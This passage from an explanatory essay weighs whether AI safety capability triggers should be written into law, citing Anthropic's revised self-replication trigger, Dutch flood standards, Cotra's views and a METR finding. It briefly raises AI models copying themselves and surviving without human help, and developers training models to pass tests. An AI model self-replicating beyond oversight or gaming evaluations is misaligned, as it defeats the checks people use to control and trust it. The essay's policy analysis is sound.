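The best argument for binding triggers is that people make better rules when no product launch is at stake. A company about to release its best model has a strong incentive to decide that a doubtful test result is harmless. There is also some evidence that triggers prompt action. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and the water boards offered extra money for dikes partly because of the 2050 deadline. If a trigger were public, hospitals and power companies could also prepare their own measures for the same date.

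Opponents can point to rules that became outdated. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require such safeguards, and it made the trigger a checkpoint for further tests instead. If the original trigger had been law, the company would have had to spend money and staff time on safeguards it considered unnecessary. Writing a test score into law would also tempt developers to train their models for the test. Even the Dutch standards, which rest on decades of flood research, have needed some correction. Cotra thinks the science of AI loss of control is too young for anyone to verify safety claims properly, and that investigators should produce more evidence first.

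That evidence takes time to gather, and at the present pace time horizons would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year research programme. A law could make the response binding without fixing a capability score. For example, if an independent evaluator found it plausible that a model had crossed a threshold, the law could give the developer 30 days to prove otherwise or put its prepared safeguards into effect. Only the regulator could revise the thresholds, and it could do so every few months. Under such a rule, METR's finding about the July models would have started the 30 days on 5 November, and Anthropic would have had to show the regulator the evidence it redacted.
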